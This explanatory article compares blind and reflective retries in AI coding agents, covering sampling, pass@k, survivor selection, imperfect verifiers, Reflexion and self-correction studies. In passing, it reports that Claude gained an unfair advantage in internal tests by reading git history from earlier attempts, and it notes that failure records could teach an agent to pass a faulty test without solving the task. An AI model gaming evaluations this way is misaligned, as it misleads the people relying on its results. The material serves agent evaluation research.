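# Blind and reflective retries in AI agents: restarting from the same context or showing the agent its failed attempts

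## What a retry is and what the next attempt is shown

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, reading their output, editing files and running tests, until it declares the task finished or uses up its budget. Agents often fail, but the same agent may well succeed if it starts the same task again. Developers therefore build retries into the software that runs agents, and they must decide what the next attempt should start from.

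In a blind retry, the software restores the original files and gives the model exactly the text it had at the start of the first attempt. In a reflective retry, the software adds information about the failure, which may be a one-line notice or a record of every command and its output. Other designs keep several unfinished attempts and choose which one to continue.

The choice between blind and reflective retries raises three questions. The first is whether the agent makes a new decision on the next attempt or repeats the old one with a different random outcome. The second is whether attempts that share information fail in ways that separate attempts could not. The third is how much compute each design uses for the extra tasks it solves.

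### The parts of a retry loop

The model takes in a context and produces an output. The context is all the text the model has at that point: the instructions, the task, and the actions and results so far. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that builds the context and runs the model's actions. These actions change a workspace, which for a coding agent is usually a copy of a project's files. When an attempt, also called a trial or a run, ends, a verifier (a set of tests or a judge) determines whether it succeeded. The scaffold then applies a stopping rule to determine whether to start another attempt.

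Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, built a small loop of this kind. Their agent, which runs on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, tries to repair 75 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The starting context contains the public issue describing the bug and the output of one test run on the faulty code. In each response, the model either runs one shell command, runs the tests, or declares the task done. The attempt ends after at most eight responses, and the scaffold then runs the bug-revealing tests once more. The attempt succeeds only if all of them pass, and the agent cannot edit the test files.

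The limit of eight responses ends an attempt, but a separate rule has to end the series of attempts. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analyses a simple rule that stops at the first verified success or at a fixed cap, where a cap of four allows four attempts including the first. This rule requires the verifier's result before the next attempt begins. If the result is late or wrong, the scaffold may keep retrying a task it has already solved, or stop on a faulty answer.

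### One failed repair and its possible restarts

One of the bugs Ye and colleagues used was in Tornado, a Python library for web servers. A test stopped with the error "current IOLoop already exists". The IOLoop is the component that waits for network events. In the failed attempt, the model declared the task done without changing any file. The scaffold could restart the task in several ways.

The first is to pass nothing on. The model receives the original prompt, and nothing in it distinguishes the second attempt from the first. (Decision theorists call a group of decision points that the decision-maker cannot tell apart an information set, and they speak of absentmindedness when one course of events passes through the same set more than once.)

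A bare notice adds only a statement that an earlier attempt did not make the tests pass and that the workspace has been reset. This still makes the retry reflective, because its context differs from the first attempt's. Ye and colleagues added this version in a follow-up experiment to separate the effect of announcing a failure from the effect of describing it.

A digest of errors lists the failed attempt's final status, failing tests, error lines and modified files. An ordinary program extracts these without using a model. For Tornado, the digest consisted of one test name, one error line and the word "none" for modified files.

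Writing a lesson takes another call to the model, which reads the task and the record of the failure and fills in a form with the suspected files, suspected functions, root cause, what failed, and next steps. Reflexion, an agent design from 2023, popularized this kind of lesson. In the Tornado case, the model diagnosed code that the failed attempt had never opened. It named the file `tornado/ioloop.py`, attributed the error to an inverted check for an existing loop, and added that it could not confirm the surrounding logic without the source. Like a digest, a lesson can leave out something important, but it can also make false claims.

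A transcript gives the next attempt the actual record of the failed one, here with each message cut to 2,000 characters and the final test output to 6,000. For Tornado, it contained a single "done" operation followed by the test log. After a longer attempt, it would contain the commands, edits and errors in order, including steps that made no progress.

The blind retry fixed the Tornado bug, and so did the retries with a transcript, a lesson, a digest, and a lesson and digest together. This case therefore provides no basis for ranking the records, but it shows that a record may add little. The original prompt already contained a test run on the faulty code, and the failed attempt changed nothing, so its final test output was very unlikely to differ. The new information was that an earlier attempt had stopped without making an edit.

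A retry is blind only if the scaffold resets both the context and the workspace, as it does in all these restarts. Otherwise, files left by the failed attempt can pass information to the next one. Leaving the files in place would have made no difference for Tornado. But if the first attempt had left a half-finished edit in `tornado/ioloop.py`, the next would have seen it on opening the file, even with a starting context identical to the original. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every attempt, because leftover files and cached data can make attempts fail together. It also reports that in some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past changes) from earlier attempts.

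### Sampling and temperature

Identical contexts usually produce different results, because each token (a word or a piece of a word) is drawn at random from a probability distribution. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The scaffold or the model's server converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token. That token is added to the context, and the process repeats.

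A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at temperature 1 one token has a probability of 75% and the only alternative has 25%, a ratio of three to one. At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes nine to one, or 90% against 10%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

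Blind retries can differ from the first attempt even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and that order changes with the size of the batch. Individual users can't control the batch size, because it depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the two attempts have different contexts from then on.

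In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced where attempts at the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from public Python projects. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview on a minimal scaffold, the median pair of attempts first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. On one task from the web framework Django, two temperature-0 attempts by the model Qwen3-32B shared their first 93 tokens. They diverged at the 94th, and one then searched for a class in a particular file while the other looked through the source directory. The first attempt ended with a patch in the wrong place, and the second with a correct fix.

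A different token is weak evidence that the agent made a different decision, because two attempts can word their reasoning differently and still make the same edit.

Temperature also affects how good the attempts are. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview on the minimal scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks per attempt at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, a larger model, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. Developers can't always adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026, a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

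Each blind retry starts from the same context, so it is a new sample from the same distribution over outputs, apart from numerical noise. These samples may not vary much. If the distribution gives one wrong edit a 95% probability, most retries will make that edit again.

### Counting successes over several attempts

Suppose an agent solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1-p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1-(1-p)^k. With p = 0.3, at least one of four attempts succeeds 76% of the time.

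A reset does not guarantee a constant p or independent outcomes. As Huang points out, it fixes what the agent receives, while both conditions are further assumptions about what the agent then does. For example, p can change if the provider changes the model between attempts, and outcomes are not independent if several attempts fail because they hit the same memory limit on the same machine.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of a benchmark's tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Researchers usually estimate it by making m attempts at each task, with m larger than k, and calculating the probability that a random k of them include a success. For a task with c successes, this probability is 1 - C(m-c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average over all tasks. A task with three successes in ten attempts scores 1 - 21/252, or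 92%, at k = 5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula 1 - (1 - p)^k would give 83%, and Huang shows that this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula produces a much larger error in the opposite direction. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers used in training. If every task had that same p, five attempts would solve 88% of them, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9%. They also found that the agent solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with the roughly 0.5% that a common p would give, so the attempts look correlated across the benchmark.

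Independent attempts at the same task will tend to succeed or fail together even without such copying, because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are close to impossible. The figures are consistent with independent attempts on tasks of unequal difficulty, but they do not prove that the attempts were independent.

### Why later attempts succeed less often

Unequal tasks have a second consequence. Take 1,000 tasks and an agent that never changes. On 500 easier tasks it succeeds with probability 0.8 per attempt, and on 500 harder ones with probability 0.2. It makes a blind retry of whatever it has not yet solved. The expected numbers are these:

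| Attempt | Easier tasks still unsolved | Harder tasks still unsolved | Solved on this attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 32% |
| 3 | 20 | 320 | 80 | 24% |

The success rate halves by the third attempt, although any given task is exactly as likely to be solved on the third attempt as on the first. The rate falls because the easier tasks tend to be solved early and leave the pool, so mostly the harder ones remain. This effect, survivor selection, also explains the apparent correlation between attempts. For a given task, the result of the first attempt does not change the chance of success on the second. But for someone who does not know which group the task belongs to, the chance of success on the second attempt is 32% after a failure and 68% after a success.

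Huang derives the size of the drop. If the success probabilities of the unsolved tasks have mean μ and variance V, the average at the next attempt is μ - V/(1-μ). In the example, μ is 0.5 and V is 0.09, so the next average is 0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32. If all tasks are equally hard, V is zero and the success rate stays the same.

Real agents show the same decline. Huang reordered four recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified and estimated coverage of 59.7%, 66.1%, 68.5% and 70.0% for caps of one to four attempts. The second attempt therefore solved about 16% of the tasks still unsolved, the third 7% and the fourth 5%. Some of the remaining tasks may be unsolvable by any agent. Anthropic's engineers consider a task that a frontier model fails in every one of many attempts more likely to be broken than too hard.

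In the study by Ye and colleagues, gpt-5.4-mini succeeded on 60% of first attempts, and blind retries of the failures with the same prompt succeeded 29.8% of the time. Whether a retry succeeded depended more on the task than on what the agent was given for the retry. Each of the 181 failures was retried five times, once blind and four times with different records. All five retries failed in 63 cases, and all five succeeded in 17. If every failure had been equally hard to repair, the success rates of the five versions would imply about 19 cases in which all five failed and 1 in which all five succeeded.

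A lower success rate on the second attempt is therefore not evidence that the agent has got worse or that a failure record has misled it. In the example above, a reflective retry that solved 40% of the 500 remaining tasks would look like a decline from 50%. It should be compared with a blind retry of the same 500 tasks, which solves 32%.

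## The case for blind retries

A failed attempt may just be bad luck. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, any one attempt will probably fail, and that failure gives no reason to change the approach. Supporters of blind retries conclude that the scaffold should restart from the same context, and that anyone who adds a record of the failed attempt has to show that it works better than another blind retry.

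A blind retry also clears the failed attempt's mistakes from the context. An agent that misreads a bug early may build the rest of its attempt on that misreading, and a summary of the attempt can carry the misreading into the next one. After a reset, the agent may still make the same mistake, but nothing in its context makes that more likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which generally favours feedback from reliable tests, warns that faulty feedback creates "a directed failure mode".

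Blind retries also work without a diagnosis, as long as the scaffold can detect that the attempt failed. The written lesson in a reflective retry is only as good as the model's explanation of the failure. Tree search, which keeps several partial attempts and picks one to extend, has a similar weakness because it has to score unfinished work. *SWE-Replay* (2026) notes that overconfident models often skew these scores.

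Blind attempts can run at the same time, so four half-hour attempts take half an hour instead of up to two hours. This can use more compute, because the scaffold runs all four even when one would have been enough. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, running up to four in sequence and stopping at the first success takes 1.9 attempts on average. Reflective retries have to run in sequence, because each one needs the record of an earlier failure.

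In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, 29.8% of blind retries succeeded even though the agent received no new evidence. This result answers critics who find it wasteful to repeat an attempt when nothing has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, for example, recommends another attempt when an outside observation has added evidence, "not merely because the previous attempt failed".

### What repeated sampling achieved

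In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much blind retries could help. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem in mathematics and programming. To test agents, they made 250 separate attempts at every issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues that each require changes to a single file. Each attempt was a complete run by the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on Moatless Tools, an open-source scaffold.

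A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts at each issue, the share solved at least once rose to 56%, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%, compared with 24.0% for a single attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7% for a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same scaffold. The five DeepSeek attempts together also cost less than one attempt by either of the other models.

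Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often approximately follows the curve c = exp(a·k^b), where the constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. For SWE-bench Lite, a = -1.84 and b = -0.21 reproduce the results for 1 and 250 attempts. The same constants give 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. Returns shrink quickly on this curve, and going from 250 attempts to 500 would add only four or five percentage points.

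More attempts don't help when the agent has almost no chance of solving the task. The Pythia models, an older family of small language models, solved none of the competitive programming problems in the study's CodeContests set, even with 10,000 samples per problem. A blind policy can still make the attempts more varied, for example by raising the temperature, but this has limits if the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

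The study also doesn't settle whether blind or reflective retries are better. All its attempts used the same prompt and settings, and Brown and colleagues suggested that access to earlier attempts might help. The rise from 15.9% to 56% began from a low starting rate. In Huang's replay of a more recent agent, which solved 59.7% of tasks on the first attempt, three more attempts added about ten percentage points.

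### Fresh samples against self-repair

A year earlier, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had compared blind and reflective retries directly. In its self-repair loop, a model writes a program and the scaffold runs it against the task's tests. If the program fails, the model receives it along with the error message, explains the fault and writes a repaired version. In the blind alternative, the model writes only fresh programs, as many as the self-repair loop's first drafts and repairs combined.

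"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of short Python problems: HumanEval, and 300 tasks from the harder APPS. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each solved 5% more tasks than 20 fresh samples, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh samples. Repair therefore helped more when applied once to many varied drafts than repeatedly to a few. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts.

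This way of counting favored self-repair because it left out the tokens spent on explanations. But Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by tokens and found the same overall trends. One reason for the small gains is that repair tends to work well on the same problems as a fresh sample does.

Poor diagnosis also limited GPT-4's repairs. Olausson and colleagues had 16 people write feedback on 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two people per program. GPT-4 then wrote repairs using either their feedback or its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human feedback and 33.3% with GPT-4's own. On a manual reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The human participants sometimes expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4 never did.

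This is good evidence that, for the models of 2023, adding the model's own diagnosis to a retry helped less than its supporters had assumed. But it also gives critics of blind retries an argument, because it shows how much an accurate diagnosis helps. If newer models diagnose their errors better, reflective retries can become more competitive. Self-repair already looked better on hard problems in 2023, when it improved GPT-3.5's results on the competition-level tasks in APPS by up to 34% over fresh samples.

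The tasks also suited fresh sampling because short programs are quick to rewrite. An agent that has spent an hour exploring a large project loses all of that work in a reset. Olausson and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in real software work, with its incomplete specifications and missing tests.

### Plain retries on HumanEval

By 2024, several elaborate agents had reported high scores on HumanEval, and their developers credited reflection, debugging or search. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested whether plain retries would do as well. Their "retry" baseline called the model up to five times at temperature 0 and stopped when a program passed the example tests in the problem description. Answers can still differ at temperature 0 because of numerical noise. A second baseline, "warming", raised the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third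 attempts and 0.5 for the last two.

They compared these baselines with Reflexion, the tree-search agent LATS, and LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution step by step. The figures below are GPT-4 averages over five runs on all 164 problems.

| Design | Problems solved | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |
| Retry | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% |
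| LDB | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LATS | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |

Warming matched the best agent, and Reflexion and LATS did no better than a single attempt. LATS also cost more than 50 times as much as warming. With an older version of GPT-4, warming scored 90.6%, Reflexion 80.2% and LATS 83.5%.

Critics of the comparison are right that HumanEval is small, was already easy for GPT-4, and supplies tests. A single attempt left only about 17 of the 164 problems unsolved, so reflection had little room to help, and the gap between one attempt and warming is about six problems. The example tests gave the plain baselines an easy way to recognize most failures, which many real tasks lack. Reflexion and LATS also generated their own tests, so their lower scores may be partly due to bad tests rather than bad reflection.

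Defenders reply that the elaborate agents had been promoted on their HumanEval results, so the claim that reflection caused the gains should have held up against five plain attempts on that benchmark. This argument works against the claims of 2024, but it doesn't settle what happens on longer tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may prove useful on harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

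### Parallel and sequential attempts by recent agents

Some newer studies compare the two policies on such tasks using stronger models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They allowed each method five attempts per task. The parallel attempts were independent, while in the sequential version the agent began each attempt after the first with a model-written summary of the previous one.

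The result depended on whether the agent had access to the tests. Without them, a single attempt solved 68.2% of tasks on average. The average rose to 72.3% when the model made five parallel attempts and picked the one it judged best, but only to 69.3% when it made five attempts in sequence and the last one counted. GPT-5.4 did worse after four rounds of revision (73.0%) than in a single attempt (75.3%). This fits the argument that a model without outside feedback can carry its early mistakes forward.

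When the tests were available, the sequential agent also learned whether its previous attempt had passed. It solved 87.1% of tasks in at least one of its five attempts, compared with 82.0% for parallel attempts, and its rate was higher with all three models. Wang and colleagues also report pass@1, on which the parallel attempts scored 82.0% and the sequential agent 76.9%. But a scaffold that has the tests can keep any successful attempt, so the share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant to a retry loop.

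This is probably the most useful recent comparison of blind and reflective retries, and it favors reflective retries where a reliable test exists. However, the five-point gap amounts to between four and five of the 89 tasks, averaged over only two runs. The methods had the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, and the sequential agent used extra tokens on summaries.

The type of task matters too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and 2026 budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and compared spending a fixed total on one long run with spreading it over several shorter ones. Parallel runs helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions that the models answered without tools. They helped least on software, command-line and mathematics tasks, in which the agent works in an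 environment that keeps its state. A likely reason is that each new run has to repeat the groundwork. However, the long runs were not reset, so the study compares starting again with carrying on, and is weaker evidence about what to show the agent after a reset.

Continuing from earlier work does not always beat starting over, even in command-line tasks. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one million tokens per run on five Terminal-Bench tasks, chosen because a single attempt sometimes solved them. It compared making three fresh attempts with making one attempt and then restoring up to two saved states from it. Fresh attempts solved more of the 25 combinations of task and run. In a follow-up on one task, however, restoring a saved state led to success after 67% of failed first attempts, while fresh attempts succeeded 38% of the time overall, so a good intermediate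 state can be worth keeping.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of agents that act by writing programs, reports the clearest loss for plain resampling at equal token budgets. Guidance compiled for the observed failure raised the recovery rate by 15.9 points over resampling at a budget of 2,000 tokens, and by 14.7 points at 5,000. But guidance for a different type of failure worked equally well, as did a fixed template for the task. Each recovered 86.1% of failures within five retries, compared with 85.3% for the matched guidance. The agents seem to have needed better instructions, so a developer could put a fixed template in the original prompt and keep the retries blind.

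Some comparisons that appear to favour reflection give it an advantage that blind retries do not get. In Simhadri (2026), *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version of Reflexion scored 78.4% on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 63.3% for a majority vote over three independent attempts. But the Reflexion agent had up to seven attempts, and the scaffold stopped it as soon as its answer matched the answer key. FEVER has only three possible answers, so an agent that keeps changing its answer will soon reach the right one. The paper does not test blind retries with the same seven attempts and the same key. Simhadri acknowledges that the accuracy would be lower in real use, where no key exists.

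Studies of pure reasoning have produced conflicting results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found parallel sampling better for three models on competition mathematics. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found sequential sampling better on graduate-level science questions, by 6.6 to 8.9 points at equal token budgets. The models in both studies had no workspace to reset or actions to repeat, so I would not apply either result to agents.

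### Repeated attempts against an imperfect verifier

Everything so far assumes that the scaffold can recognize a success. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, each further attempt is another chance to accept one. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, and each attempt has a 2% chance of wrongly passing the check. The chance that the scaffold accepts a wrong answer is under 10% within five attempts, but rises to 1 - 0.98^50, or about 64%, within 50.

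On solvable tasks, false passes limit accuracy. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the scaffold stops at the first pass, the accepted answer is correct with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts the scaffold allows. With f = 2%, this probability is 94% when p = 30% but only 33% when p = 1%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass the tests for short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and ran those that passed the ordinary tests against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

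The problem also gets worse with more attempts, because survivor selection leaves mostly hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks on every attempt and never solves another 500, and every attempt at any task has a 2% chance of a false pass. Count a correct answer as a gain of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 4. The third attempt yields about 58 correct answers and 12 false passes, a net gain of 10. The fourth yields about 28 correct answers and 10.5 false passes, a net loss of 14. In this example, the scaffold should stop after three attempts, even if more are free.

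Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. They also say that their findings weaken earlier support for resampling, including the support in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper all three had worked on.

A low cap on blind retries keeps most of their benefit, since the first few retries solve the most tasks. Poor tests on a subset of tasks caused much of the effect, and a proof checker does not accept wrong proofs. Reflective retries carry the same risk if they stop when an answer passes the same faulty test. The record of failed attempts may raise the chance of a correct answer, or it may show the agent how to pass the test without solving the task.

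Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. A blind retry handles an occasional false rejection fairly well because it just samples another solution, whereas in a reflective retry the agent would see its correct solution marked wrong. Unreliable tests, which might pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next, are harder to deal with. They affected 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues.

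Without tests, the scaffold has to choose among the attempts itself, and much of the gain disappears. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues increased a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by voting or with a scoring model improved accuracy at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, parallel attempts reached 82.0% when tests picked the answer and 72.3% when the model did.

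Better verifiers recover some of this loss. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the test report for a patch, and used it to choose among eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved rose from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5%. The new verifier's result was still below the share of tasks that at least one of the eight attempts solved, so it sometimes failed to pick a correct patch.

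## The case for showing the agent its failure

If the verifier is right, a failed attempt rules out at least one answer. In a blind retry, the agent doesn't see that information, so it may try the same answer again. Supporters of reflective retries consider this wasteful, since the scaffold has already used compute to get the evidence.

Suppose a bug has four equally plausible causes, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent picks the right one. Each blind attempt has a 25% chance, so at least one of four attempts succeeds 68% of the time. An agent that rules out every cause it has tried always succeeds within four attempts, and needs 2.5 on average.

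The benefit depends on how often the agent makes the same mistake. Let p be the probability of the right answer and w the probability of one particular wrong answer. If the agent rules out that wrong answer and keeps the relative probabilities of the other answers the same, its chance of success becomes p/(1-w). With p = 5% and w = 95%, a single failure makes the next attempt certain to succeed. With p = 30% and w = 1%, the chance rises only to 30.3%.

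On a long coding task, an agent can write the same mistaken fix in thousands of ways, so ruling out one exact patch may achieve little. The agent has to use the failed attempt to rule out a whole group of patches, such as every fix in the wrong file. To do that, it needs some idea of why the attempt failed.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the argument. An agent that sees its earlier answers and their results can always ignore them and act like an agent that sees only the question. The best policy with the history is therefore at least as good as the best policy without it.

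This proof is sound, but it concerns the best possible policy, and a real model may use the history badly. Liu and colleagues found this in a model trained by reinforcement learning (which makes rewarded outputs more likely) to answer in a single turn. They told it to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row.

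### How Reflexion works

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known design for reflective retries. The design has three roles, and one language model can fill all of them. The actor attempts the task, and the evaluator, or verifier, scores the attempt. The self-reflection model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in its context.

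```
lessons = []
repeat up to the maximum number of attempts:
    reset the environment
    attempt = actor(task, lessons)
    score = evaluator(attempt)
    if score is a pass: return attempt
    lesson = self_reflection(attempt, score, lessons)
    lessons = the last N of (lessons + [lesson])
return failure
```

The cap N is usually between one and three, which keeps the context short. The cap also removes old lessons, so after several failures the agent may go back to an idea it has already tried.

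One of the examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first attempt, the agent went to desk 1, where the description listed both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug and left to look for a lamp. At desk 2, it wrote that it had found one, although the description listed none. It tried twice to use the lamp, nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

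In its lesson, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues present this as the agent correcting its plan. However, in the second attempt the agent took the mug first and then used the lamp, the same order criticized in the lesson. The useful part of the lesson was probably the lamp's location, which the agent had already seen and overlooked.

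### Reflexion's results and the feedback behind them

Shinn and colleagues tested the design on several kinds of task with the models of 2023. The agents received different feedback on each.

| Benchmark | Feedback after an attempt | Without lessons | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | A rule that detected repeated actions and overlong attempts | about 75% | 97% |
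| HotpotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with Wikipedia search | Right or wrong, according to the answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, another set of short Python problems | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80% | 77% |

The fairest comparison with blind retries is on ALFWorld. When a rule detected a failure, both agents reset the environment and started again, but only the Reflexion agent first wrote a lesson from the failed attempt. The baseline agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the Reflexion agent kept solving more tasks and completed 130 of the 134 within 12 attempts.

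On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, blind retries solved none of the questions that the agent had missed the first time, even at a temperature of 0.7. This supports the argument that an agent without feedback can repeat one mistake indefinitely. But the Reflexion agent needed the answer key to find out that it was wrong.

The HumanEval comparison is weaker because its baseline was a single attempt, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lessons rather than the extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues later gave GPT-4 plain retries on the same problems, and these did better than Reflexion.

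Two further experiments tested Reflexion with parts removed. On HotpotQA questions supplied with the relevant text, adding a written lesson to the transcript of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points over the transcript alone. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with full Reflexion. It stayed at 60% with tests but no written lessons, and fell to 52% with lessons but no tests, because it had no way to detect that a program was already correct and broke it with further edits. Each 8-point gap in the Rust results is only four problems, but the results suggest that the improvement depended on having both tests and lessons.

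Reflexion did worse than a single attempt on MBPP because the model wrote bad tests for its own programs. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the lessons were not helping. With starchat-beta, a small open model, Reflexion scored 26% on HumanEval, the same as the baseline.

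### Three possible sources of benefit

A failure record can help in several ways, and a typical lesson combines them.

Error output is evidence from outside the model. A failed test may show that a function returned 7 instead of 8, which the agent could not have known for certain before running the test.

**The model's diagnosis** is an inference from evidence the model already has. Writing a diagnosis takes extra computation and may bring out something the agent overlooked, such as the lamp on desk 1, but the diagnosis can also be wrong.

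Knowing only that an attempt failed gives the agent a reason to drop its old answer. It also lets the scaffold retry only the failed attempts and leave correct answers alone, which helps even if the agent learns nothing from its failures.

A reflective agent can therefore outperform a single attempt even when its diagnoses are useless. Simhadri's Reflexion agent may have improved its FEVER score this way, because the scaffold used the answer key to decide when to stop. Ye and colleagues compared different failure records, which can help separate these effects.

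### Self-correction without outside feedback

The most influential evidence against relying on a model's own diagnosis comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked a model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the scaffold checked each answer against the answer key and stopped when it was correct. In the other, the model had to decide without outside feedback whether to keep its answer.

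| Model and benchmark | One answer | Two rounds with the key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it, although the model wrote the same kind of review in both versions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

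On CommonSenseQA, almost all of GPT-3.5's gain with written reviews could have come from knowing which answers were wrong. Each question has five options. A model that got 75.8% right, then guessed at random among the untried options whenever the answer key marked it wrong, would reach 87.9% after two more guesses. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with written reviews.

This is why good results with error output don't necessarily show that the model's diagnosis helped. Huang and colleagues name Reflexion among the methods that relied on answer keys, and HotpotQA is the clearest case. Where a task comes with tests, they consider running the program a reliable check and the error messages helpful. Their result is therefore not a case against reflective retries for coding agents, but it is a reason to test the lesson separately from the error output.

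Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction came from a poor original prompt. In one earlier study, a model had to write sentences using a list of concepts, but only the review stage made it clear that every concept was required. Self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single answer included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%.

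Later studies have narrowed the claim. One reply, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), found that models can fix mistakes they cannot find themselves, provided they are told where the error is. This helps the case for failure records, because a failing test often shows at least roughly where the error is.

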